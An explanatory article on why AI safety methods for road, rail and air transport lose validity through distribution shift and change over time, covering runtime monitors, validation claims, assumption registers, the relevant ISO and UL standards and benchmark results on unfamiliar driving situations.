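# How AI safety methods for transport fail in real traffic or go out of date, and how to keep them valid

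## What safety methods in transport do, and the two ways they lose validity

Neural networks detect pedestrians for driver-assistance systems and plan the paths of driverless taxis. In research projects, they also set traffic lights and use camera images to guide aircraft to a runway. Their errors can kill people, so engineers add safety methods, which are techniques that prevent, detect or measure dangerous behaviour by an AI system. Some methods run on board while the vehicle moves, some run before release in a simulator or on recorded data, and others run after release on reports from the road.

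A safety method can itself be wrong. Developers mostly check it on recordings, in simulators and on test tracks. Real traffic differs from all three and keeps changing. A method may therefore work poorly on its first day in a new city, or work well for two years and then stop working even though nobody has changed it.

### Five kinds of method

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is probably the most familiar safety method. The US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires it on all new light vehicles under a rule it amended in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In April 2026 it was still uncertain whether and when the rule would take effect, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026).

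*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) fully documents one such system, SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. When the radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image at that spot, and the car brakes at full power if the network identifies a pedestrian. The system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for one that isn't there. The designers rated the second error as much harder for the driver to control, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed but can do nothing about a sudden stop. They set numerical limits on both errors. Within 50 metres, for example, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians.

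SMIRK also contains a runtime monitor, a component that watches an AI system in operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. This monitor, which its designers call a safety cage, compares each camera input with the training data and rejects input that looks too different. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a different kind of monitor. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that break these limits or risk a collision. The post gives no figures on how often the layer blocks a trajectory or misses one it should have blocked.

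An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how far to trust an output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews many versions. A simple one is the largest probability that a classifier assigns to any of its possible answers. A sign reader that gives 0.98 to "speed limit 50" has high confidence. If it instead gives 0.41 to that and 0.38 to "speed limit 80", its confidence is low, and the car can slow down or ask for help. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends tracking such scores across a fleet, since a change in them can be an early sign that the road no longer resembles the training data.

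Developers run a scenario test suite before release. SMIRK's developers used a grid search, in which they chose several values for each variable in an encounter, such as the car's speed or the pedestrian's direction, and ran the combinations in the simulator. This method is systematic, but it covers only the variables that the developers thought to include.

Crash-risk models, the last kind, estimate how likely a crash is and how severe it would be. A motorway control room might use one to estimate the probability of a collision in the next ten minutes from speeds, traffic density and rainfall. Most of these models are based on a formula that *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a white paper for the US Department of Transportation (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), gives as R = P × S, where R is risk, P is the probability of a hazard and S is its severity. For AI components, P is hard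 to estimate because many of the hazards that engineers expect come from inputs that nobody considered in training, and a failure rate from the test set does not cover those.

Results from all these methods can go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the designers built the system for. SMIRK's domain is deliberately tiny, but its safety case still needed 34 documents and data sets for a single machine-learning component.

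### The system and the method that protects it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human performing the driving task. The monitor that checks it, the test suite that examines it and the model that predicts its crash rate are separate from it, and each has its own data and errors. The distinction depends on the role each one plays, so a component that serves as a safety method can itself need another safety method. For example, SMIRK's pedestrian detector protects people from a driver's mistakes, and SMIRK also has a safety cage to protect them from the detector's mistakes.

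Either the driving system or its monitor can fail to generalise while the other copes, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does. If a robotaxi fleet moves to a city with heavy snow, the planner may handle the snow well while the monitor, which has no snow in its reference data, rejects one sound trajectory after another and leaves cars standing in the road. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by a former safety adviser to the US regulator, describes stopped robotaxis that blocked streets and kept emergency vehicles out. Alternatively, the planner may fail and the monitor may pass its bad plans. A test suite without snow would give the same good results in both cases.

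How independent a monitor is from the model it watches depends on how it is built. Hodge and colleagues distinguish monitors that use the model's internal features, which are efficient but inherit its weaknesses, from monitors that wrap a second algorithm around the model. Yu and colleagues warn of common-mode errors, where one fault disables several supposedly redundant parts. For example, five networks that vote on an image will all be wrong together if they all had the same poor training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator that tests it and a Critic that evaluates it, all built around one foundation model (a large general-purpose network). Sharing the model probably improves all three, but a gap in it could affect both the driving and the evaluation of that driving.

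### Random splits and what they assume

Developers usually validate a learned method with a procedure from general machine learning. They collect examples labeled with the correct answers, shuffle them, and set a share aside as a test set. They fit the model to the rest and report its error on the test set. In cross-validation, they repeat this several times, holding out a different share each time.

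The test error predicts the error on the road only if every example, past and future, is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. Traffic recordings violate the independence condition. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, and random splitting will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 benchmark datasets, calls this a blind spot of the standard protocol, because random splitting puts related observations in both sets when data are ordered in time, belong to groups or lie close together in space. The study also found random splitting adequate for typical datasets without a time structure, but it suits traffic data badly because they usually have all three kinds of structure.

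Some researchers split their data by place for this reason. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) used four of a dataset's recording locations for training and model selection, and two others for the final test. Non-random splits can still let training and test data overlap. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in a standard benchmark for driving models were within four metres of a training scene, which inflated the scores. Splitting by place also doesn't test whether a model still works on data recorded later.

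### Two things that can change

Write x for what a component receives, such as a camera image, and y for the right answer, such as "pedestrian". The joint distribution of the two has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each input x occurs, and P(y | x) describes how likely each outcome y is given that input. Training chooses the parameters θ of a model f to minimize the average loss, E[L(f_θ(x), y)], over the training distribution, P_train. Performance on the road depends on the average loss over a different distribution, which *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) calls P_test. The θ that minimizes the loss over P_train generally doesn't minimize it over P_test. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those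 it encounters in use.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The standard causes are changes in weather, lighting or camera, both for cars and for the landing aircraft in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night (the numbers are invented). On a test set with 95% daytime encounters, its miss rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. In a winter service where half the encounters happen in the dark, the rate is 11%, although neither the detector nor the meaning of "pedestrian" has changed. The developers could have predicted this by reweighting their own results. If a condition never occurs in their data, they have no results to reweight, and the remedy, as Taschin and colleagues note, is to collect more data where possible.

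Concept drift is a change over time in P(y | x), the probability of an output y given an input x. Suppose a city bans right turns on red. A camera image of a red light and an empty crossing looks the same as it did before the ban, but the correct action has changed from "turn when clear" to "wait". Training on more data from before the ban would only reinforce the error. The change can also come from something the sensors do not capture. Taschin and colleagues studied controllers that learn to set traffic lights. In that setting, the same queue at a junction can be followed by quite different traffic over the next few minutes if, for example, a concert has just ended nearby.

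The two problems call for different defences. A monitor that compares incoming images with the training images can detect snow but not the turn ban, because the images still match after the ban. Someone can detect the ban's effect only by establishing the right answer later and comparing it with the system's output. For this reason, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* pairs live monitoring with checks against delayed or curated labels.

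Authors use these terms differently. The IEEE Spectrum essay defines "model drift" as a change in the relation between input and output, but its example, a fleet that moves to a city with different buses, is mainly a change in P(x) in the notation above. Hodge and colleagues group concept shift and label shift (a change in how common each kind of object is) under "semantic shifts".

Staying inside the operational design domain also doesn't guarantee familiar input. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may hold too few pictures of it for the model to learn. The domain defines the conditions the system is meant to handle, but the model has learned only some of them.

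### Why traffic strains the assumption

Rare situations are common when taken together, because there are so many kinds. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd event, and each occurred once in a million miles, a car would meet one of them every hundred miles on average. Even a sizeable dataset of 100,000 recorded miles would contain no examples of about nine in ten of the kinds. These figures are also invented, but Waymo reports that its cars drive millions of miles a week and meet one-in-a-million events weekly.

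Other road users react to a vehicle in real traffic, but in a recording the surrounding cars repeat what they did on the day, whatever the system under test decides. Waymo compares this to "stepping into a video replay". If the system brakes hard, the recorded driver behind neither brakes nor swerves. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions affect which inputs it sees next, so P(x) depends on the system as well as the road. Most closed-loop tests take place in simulators, which introduce a sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. Borg and colleagues encountered one form of this gap with SMIRK, where simulated training data mainly limited the value of the negative examples, the objects that are not pedestrians.

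Roads and rules change as well. The IEEE Spectrum essay lists new types of cars, bikes and scooters, construction zones and traffic patterns among the things that force constant updates. Some changes in traffic are predictable, such as the Monday rush hour, but others, such as accidents, are not. Taschin and colleagues point out that when traffic dynamics change, the values a signal controller has learned become obsolete.

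*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that less of this problem is specific to AI than the literature often suggests. Developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet, which is a problem for hand-written rules too. Learning adds dependence on a dataset and a model whose inner workings engineers cannot inspect to find out where its competence ends. The argument seems right, and it implies that replacing a learned monitor with fixed rules does not by itself remove the problem.

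### Generalisation failure and timeliness decay

A generalisation failure occurs when a method works on its validation data but less well in conditions those data did not represent. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, as reported in the IEEE Spectrum essay, a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had discarded the laser measurements that showed the true position.

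Timeliness decay is a method's loss of validity over time because traffic, the system it protects or the underlying AI technology has changed. The turn ban is an example of changed traffic. An example of changed technology is Waymo's replacement of many specialised modules, such as one that detected when a light turned green, with a few large models. A test suite written for a stand-alone traffic-light module may still run without error but provide little information about the car.

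These two failures do not correspond exactly to covariate shift and concept drift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for American roads and shipped to Britain. The same view of a junction there calls for the other lane, so P(y | x) differs even if no time has passed. In practice, the two failures differ in when they can be found. A careful test in Britain would expose the first before the car went on sale, but no test before release can expose a rule that the city council has not yet passed.

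The two can also combine, most likely through a software update. Suppose a monitor learned what normal trajectories look like from version 1 of a planner, and version 2 takes corners more tightly and more safely. Even on a street the car has driven a thousand times, the monitor now receives trajectories unlike any in its training data, and it may raise false alarms or miss an unsafe one. The planner has improved, so this is not a regression (a fault that an update introduces into behaviour that previously worked), and tests of the planner alone would find no problem.

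A unit error can do the same and be harder to notice. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. The module then treats a reading of 30 as a hot day, while the rest of the system treats it as below freezing. They class this as a covariate shift, but for a downstream component that receives only the number, 30 is an ordinary input whose meaning has changed, so a check for unusual values would pass it. Cases like these are the reason for revalidation, which means repeating some or all of the tests behind a safety claim after something relevant has changed.

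Anyone who must deploy a safety method, or judge whether it is ready, starts by stating exactly what it has been shown to do, then tests it and its monitors in unfamiliar conditions, in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. They then work out how fast its accuracy falls as traffic changes, whether it still fits the AI systems now in use, and who reviews it in service. They can then check these steps against three robotaxi failures, one of which led to a recall over school buses.

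## Stating what a method has been shown to do, and under what conditions

Suppose a company builds a runtime monitor for the pedestrian detector in its driverless cars. The monitor receives the same camera images as the detector and raises an alarm when the detector seems to have missed somebody, and the car then slows down. The developers test it on daytime recordings from two cities and report that "the monitor catches 94% of missed pedestrians". (The company and all its figures are invented.)

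Nobody can do much with that sentence. A monitor that raised the alarm all day long would catch 100%, so the figure means little without the number of false alarms. It is also unclear whether a pedestrian missed at night, or 200 metres away, counts against the monitor. A usable claim is longer:

> When version 4.2 of the detector misses a pedestrian within 50 metres of the car, version 1.3 of the monitor raises an alarm within 0.3 seconds in at least 90% of encounters. The monitor raises at most one false alarm per ten hours of driving. The claim applies in daylight and dry weather, at up to 50 km/h, on the mapped streets of the two test cities, with the current camera. It is based on recordings from March to June 2026 and expires on 30 June 2027.

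This version has a measure, a threshold, an operational design domain, version numbers and a date, and an outsider with suitable recordings could prove it false. The threshold is lower than the test result because the test was small. In the dry-weather recordings, the monitor caught 376 of the 400 encounters in which the detector missed someone, or 94% (95% confidence interval about 91% to 96%). The developers counted encounters rather than video frames because near-identical frames would have inflated the sample.

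They also had 20 encounters in light rain, of which the monitor caught 18. They left rain out of the claim because the interval around that 90% rate runs from about 70% to 97%, so the true rate could be unacceptably low. The claim has an expiry date so that somebody looks at the evidence again even if nobody has noticed a change.

### Where the threshold comes from

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target. The acceptance criterion sets the tolerable risk, for example one accident per so many kilometres, and a manufacturer can derive it from traffic statistics. The validation target is a value used to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of a certain length without hazardous behaviour.

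The monitor's 90% is a requirement on one component, and the company has to calculate it from a limit for the whole car. Let λ be the number of pedestrians per kilometre who are in the car's path, m the share of them that the detector misses, and c the share of those misses that the monitor catches. The rate of misses without an alarm is then

r = λ · m · (1 − c)

If the car meets one such pedestrian every 200 km and the detector misses 2% of them, it misses one every 10,000 km. If the company accepts one miss without an alarm per 100,000 km, then c, the share of misses that trigger an alarm, must be at least 90%.

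The formula also shows why the claim has to name the detector version. Suppose an update halves the detector's miss rate to 1%. The remaining misses are the difficult ones, perhaps people half hidden behind vans, and the monitor catches only 75% of them. Before the update, with c at 94%, the car had one miss without an alarm about every 167,000 km. Now it has one every 80,000 km, which breaks the limit even though the detector has improved and the monitor has not changed.

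At a 2024 seminar, experts from the car, aviation and machine-learning fields regarded a "safety metric" for a learned component as a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*). They recommended attaching metrics to requirements instead of components. In the example, the requirement is at most one miss without an alarm per 100,000 km. The 90% is valid only as long as λ and m keep their values.

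### The assumption register

The claim depends on more conditions than fit into a paragraph. The developers can list these assumptions in a register, along with an observation that would prove each one false and the action they have agreed to take if they see it.

| Assumption | Observation that would prove it false | Action |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera:** every car has the camera and image settings used in the recordings | A car reports another part number or other image-processing software | Withdraw the claim for that car and repeat the tests with the new images |
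| **Rainfall:** the weather is dry | The rain sensor responds | Slow to 30 km/h and end the trip without relying on the monitor |
| **Street lighting:** daylight, and not lamps, lights the scene | The camera's exposure time exceeds the longest in the test recordings | Slow to 30 km/h and log the place |
| **Detector:** version 4.2 is running | The version number changes | Repeat the monitor's tests before the update goes out |
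| **People:** clothing and mobility devices resemble those in the recordings | In a monthly random sample of 1,000 encounters, more than ten show a kind with fewer than 30 test examples | Collect examples, work out the catch rate for that kind, and restrict routes if it may be below 90% |
| **Exposure:** the car meets at most one pedestrian in its path per 200 km | Fleet logs show a higher rate over a month | Recalculate the threshold |

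The lighting entry is more specific than "daytime" because a car in an underpass at noon is driving under artificial light, which the test recordings do not include.

The entry on people is the hardest to check because no sensor on the car flags an unusual coat or wheelchair, so someone has to look at a random sample of the pictures. If the company reviewed only the encounters that triggered an alarm, it would never see the people whom both the detector and the monitor overlooked. The register also shows that the recordings were made between March and June. They will contain few heavy winter coats, so the claim may not hold in winter. The company should collect winter data before December or make the claim expire sooner.

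Some assumptions need checking more often than others. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) distinguish statistical relationships that change from those that stay fixed, for example because a physical mechanism produces them. We can expect only the fixed ones to hold beyond the training data. The optics of a given lens are fixed, so it is probably enough to check assumptions about them when the lens is replaced. What people wear and ride changes continually, so assumptions about it need regular checks.

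### What the standards require

The older standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It assumes the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. A detector that runs exactly as built but still misses a man in a wheelchair has not malfunctioned in this sense.

ISO 21448 covers that gap. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two forms. The specification is insufficient if the developers left wheelchairs out of the requirements, and the performance is insufficient if the requirements include wheelchairs but the network recognises them poorly. A triggering condition is whatever in the scene activates the weakness. The standard's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway.

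The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, and it has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown ones. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly, but they can only estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones, for instance by driving long distances. If a car covers N kilometres without a hazardous event, the 95% upper limit on its event rate is about 3/N. To support its limit of one unflagged miss per 100,000 km, the company in the example would therefore need to drive about 300,000 km without one, using the same software throughout and in representative traffic.

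ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to the AI elements inside a vehicle, including the trained model. Developers use it alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's state of charge, starts by deciding which parts of the system fall under ISO 26262 and which under ISO/PAS 8800. Those two standards were enough because the system had no complex sensors. A camera-based monitor would also need ISO 21448.

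The specification recommends deriving the requirements for an AI component from several sources. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), these include a definition of the input space (the range of inputs the component must handle) and weaknesses found in operation. The input space is defined more concretely than the operational design domain, for example by a range of exposure times rather than by "daylight".

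The August 2024 draft of ISO's specification also contains something close to an assumption register. Its example of a safety argument includes "assurance claim points", which give extra support for a particular assumption, inference or piece of evidence. Another clause covers re-evaluating the argument periodically during operation. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) likewise describes the argument in ISO/PAS 8800 as work that continues throughout the system's life.

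*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that somebody has already broken the vehicle's risk criterion down into error rates for the AI component. The paper finds that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, where the car drives itself and a person must be ready to take over. The objection is serious, because the calculation above was short only because the example supplied λ and m. A real company would have to measure both, with their uncertainties, before the 90% meant anything.

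The American standard UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and everything its safety depends on, including maintenance and infrastructure. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, whereas ISO 21448 also covers driver assistance. Each clause lists topics called prompt elements, which Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes as graded from mandatory to recommended. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the panel behind the standard, told the magazine, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." Developers use it to find gaps in a safety argument, and UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

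UL 4600 lets a developer leave a difficult condition out of the operational design domain, but the developer must then argue that leaving it out does not create an unacceptable risk. UL's example is a vehicle whose domain excludes snow. Snow can still begin to fall during a trip, so the developer has to show that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in that place for the occasional stop to be acceptable. The monitor's exclusion of rain needs the same kind of argument. The standard also covers timeliness decay, since it addresses changes over the vehicle's life in the types of object on the road and in how they behave.

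ISO 21448 has covered every level of driving automation since 2022, but *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for Level 3 and above, and adds UL 4600 and a newer standard, ISO 5083. For a driverless car, it seems sensible to use ISO 21448 to search for weaknesses, ISO/PAS 8800 for the evidence on each learned component, and UL 4600 to check the whole safety argument.

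A safety case should name the editions of the standards it follows, because standards change too. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, but a second edition was in working draft in July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and is preparing a series of full standards on the same subject. Work began in June 2026 on two companion reports from DIN, the German standards body, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. UL 4600 is in its third edition, which added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

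### The domain in road, air and rail transport

Under ISO 21448, an operational design domain can include conditions of place, time and environment, and of the vehicle itself, such as its speed or computing capacity. Companies describe their domains in different ways and levels of detail, and Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the seminar's experts called this a critical issue. One company may call "light rain" what another calls "rain", and a test result from the first company is then weak evidence about performance in the second company's domain.

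A car and its monitor can also have different domains, so the company cannot assume that the monitor works everywhere the car is fit to drive. The cars may be fit to drive at night, for example, while the evidence for the monitor covers only daytime. The company can then keep the cars off the road after dark, or let them drive and claim no credit for the monitor in the night-time part of the safety case.

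The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European aviation regulator, defines an operational domain for the whole system and a separate operational design domain for the learned component. The component's domain consists of operating parameters with their ranges and distributions. For a camera that guides aircraft to a runway, the applicant would give the lowest permitted visibility and how often each level of visibility occurs. Stating the distribution makes it possible to detect a covariate shift even when every flight stays within the permitted ranges.

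Railways have traditionally relied on numerical hazard targets. Gabler and Hiremath, in *Missing the Mark*, explain the method with a signalling system that may fail to detect a train at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The system has 70 units, including 60 axle counters, and dividing the target equally allows each unit about 7.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour. Engineers then predict each unit's failure rate from reliability data on its electronic parts.

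No such data exist for the weights of a neural network, and testing cannot supply them. By the 3/N rule, a unit would have to run for about 4.2 billion hours (some 480,000 years) without a failure to show that it meets the target. The target is also a single rate per hour, but a learned component's failure rate depends heavily on what it encounters. Gabler and Hiremath conclude that the hardware targets may remain relevant but that AI needs new ones.

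They also report that the railway software standard EN 50716 marks AI as "Not Recommended" in systems with a safety integrity level, which sets how rigorously a system must be developed. The marking is weaker than a ban and depends on what the system does. An operator can much more easily use AI to manage crowds on a platform, as Dubai's metro has tried, than to decide whether a section of track is empty. This approach is cautious and easy to enforce, but it would help road developers less because detecting pedestrians is safety-critical wherever a car drives.

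### Domains that nobody can describe completely

All of this assumes that developers can write the domain down, but they may not be able to do so completely. Five conditions with ten values each already give 100,000 combinations, and developers can't list a condition they haven't thought of. According to ISO 21448, a gap in a specification can be unknown, as when the specification omits an uncommon road sign. A learned component still produces an output in such a case. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe verifying that decisions are safe in unforeseeable situations as an unsolved challenge.

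The usual reply is that the description of the domain doesn't have to be complete, as long as the safety case includes a way to detect when the vehicle has left the domain and a safe response when it does. In UL's snow example, the vehicle doesn't have to be able to drive in snow if it can detect snow and stop.

This reply is right but incomplete, because the detector of departures is another safety method that needs its own claim and its own tests in unfamiliar conditions. The vehicle's response to a departure also has to be safe, and the seminar's experts found no common understanding of how much risk is acceptable when a vehicle leaves its domain. The argument also depends on departures being rare. Suppose an unforecast shower catches one of the company's cars once in every 500 hours of driving. With 200 cars on the road for ten hours a day, that happens four times a day, and in a wet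 month it could happen 40 times a day. The register should therefore also record how often showers occur.

The company can estimate how often conditions that nobody has listed will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, puts the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If reviewers sort 10,000 encounters by kind and find 15 kinds that occurred only once, about one encounter in 670 will be of a new kind. The estimate holds only while traffic stays as it was during the recordings, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

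## Testing on roads and situations absent from the training data

The Good–Turing estimate gives the company a rough idea of how often its cars will meet something new, but not of how well they will handle it. To find out, the developers can remove every recording of one city, one type of weather or one kind of situation from the training data, train the model on the rest, and test it on what they removed. The difference between the model's performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions is called the generalisation gap.

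Simple subtraction can misstate this gap. Suppose a pedestrian detector trained in city A finds 98% of pedestrians there and 91% in city B. City B may just be harder, with narrower pavements and more parked vans. The developers can check by training a second detector on the same amount of data from both cities. If it finds 95% of the pedestrians in city B, about four of the seven points come from unfamiliarity and three from the city itself. (These figures are invented.)

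### Holding out places, weather and situations

nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, comes from Boston and Singapore. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard procedure trains and tests models on both cities, so a good score says little about a third one. Its own benchmark trains models on Singapore and tests them on Boston. It also includes a model trained on both cities, which plays the same part as the second detector above.

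*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a split in the other direction, with the driving model SparseDrive trained only on Boston and tested in both Boston and Singapore. Its average path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Some loss is unsurprising because Singapore drives on the left. The comparison has no version of SparseDrive trained on Singapore, so some of the gap may come from Singapore's streets being harder to drive.

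Leaving a city out of the training data doesn't always lower a planner's score there. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, trained the camera-based planner DrivoR with and without recordings from Pittsburgh and tested both versions there. The version trained without Pittsburgh scored 42.7 out of 100, and the version trained with it scored 39.0. They repeated the experiment with two towns in CARLA, the simulator that most academic driving research uses, and the success rate was 27.7% without those towns in training and 24.1% with them. Less data should not help, so differences of this size are probably chance variation between training runs. DrivoR had apparently not memorised these places. A new city is a hard test only if it differs from the training cities in ways that matter for driving.

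Developers also have to make their decisions without the held-out data. They save many versions of a network during training, and if they pick the one that drives best in the held-out town, that town has influenced the result. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) therefore excludes its two test towns from training, fine-tuning and the choice of version.

Holding out a type of weather takes some care because its effects remain after it ends. If developers hold out rain but keep recordings of wet roads after a shower, the training data still contain the reflections they wanted to test. The vehicle can also differ. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies driving models whose car has changed physically since training, for example in mass.

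Trajectory predictors, which forecast where a road user will be over the next few seconds, can be tested on unfamiliar situations without new recordings. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, August 2026) did this by re-splitting about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset. One test withheld from training the 15% of scenes with the most bystanders (road users with no influence on the car) and then deleted the bystanders, which should leave a good forecast unchanged. A second test withheld the 15% of scenes that were most safety-critical for the car, and a third withheld groups of unusual road layouts.

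With an ordinary random split, the predictors' average error in predicting final positions grew by less than 1% between validation and test data, but it grew by 21% on scenes with bystanders removed, 11% on safety-critical scenes and 13% on unusual layouts. On the safety-critical scenes, the share of forecasts that collided with another road user also rose by 26%.

The safety-critical scenes may be harder even for a predictor trained on them, so that result may reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The test with road layouts is more convincing because the withheld roads were probably not harder in themselves. One of the five predictors was deliberately simple and received no data about the map or other road users. Its error fell by about 5% on the withheld roads, while the other four predictors' errors grew by 8% to 37%. However, Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once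 per test, so small differences between predictors may be due to chance.

Their results also show why a gap should always be reported with the scores behind it. On the safety-critical scenes, the collision rate of a predictor called AutoBot rose by 45%, more than any other predictor's, but only from 2.2% to 3.2%. Every other predictor had a rate above 3.2% even on familiar scenes.

### Changing one thing at a time

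A held-out city changes the road layout, the traffic and the local habits all at once, so developers can't tell which change caused a low score there. In a paired test, they run the same situation twice and change one thing. The company in the earlier example, which has few winter coats in its spring recordings, could film 50 crossings on a test track, each once with a person in a summer jacket and once with the same person in a heavy coat. Suppose the detector finds the person both times in 37 crossings, only in the jacket in ten, only in the coat in one, and neither time in two. If coats made no difference, the 11 crossings with different results should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

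*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) applied this design to complete driving models. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes in a large CARLA town. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary drive. The other has the same road, starting point and traffic, plus a change from one of 17 new classes. For example, a zebra may cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car may stand at an odd angle. Some changes, such as a construction site in the opposite lane, should make no difference to the driving.

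The success rate is the share of routes the car completes without a serious infraction. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), collisions, traffic violations, blockages and timeouts count as failures, but driving too slowly does not. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models three times each and averaged the results. They also ran a rule-based expert.

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Fall in points | Relative fall |
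|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

SimLingo, a vision-language model that drives with one front camera, succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the changed ones, a fall of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% in relative terms. The paper's headline figure, an average fall of 22.8%, is the mean of the seven relative falls. The mean fall in percentage points is 15.0. A passenger would care more about SimLingo's failure rate, which more than doubled, from 20.7% to 45.0%.

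Relative changes also swing widely when the starting score is low. The benchmark's combined score is the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that deducts points for infractions. On routes where the car must steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, UniAD's combined score rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

The rule-based expert reads the position of every object directly from the simulator, and the researchers extended its rules to handle the new situations. Its 95.3% result shows that the changed routes are solvable, but not that a car with ordinary sensors could drive them or that hand-written rules generalise better than learned ones.

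### Blocked roads and printed walls

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four models with the best scores on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. These models did worst in situations that called for behaviour that was rare in training, where their combined scores fell by 54% on average.

In one such class, lorries, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score, although the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), lost 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed, so a better detector would not have prevented that crash.

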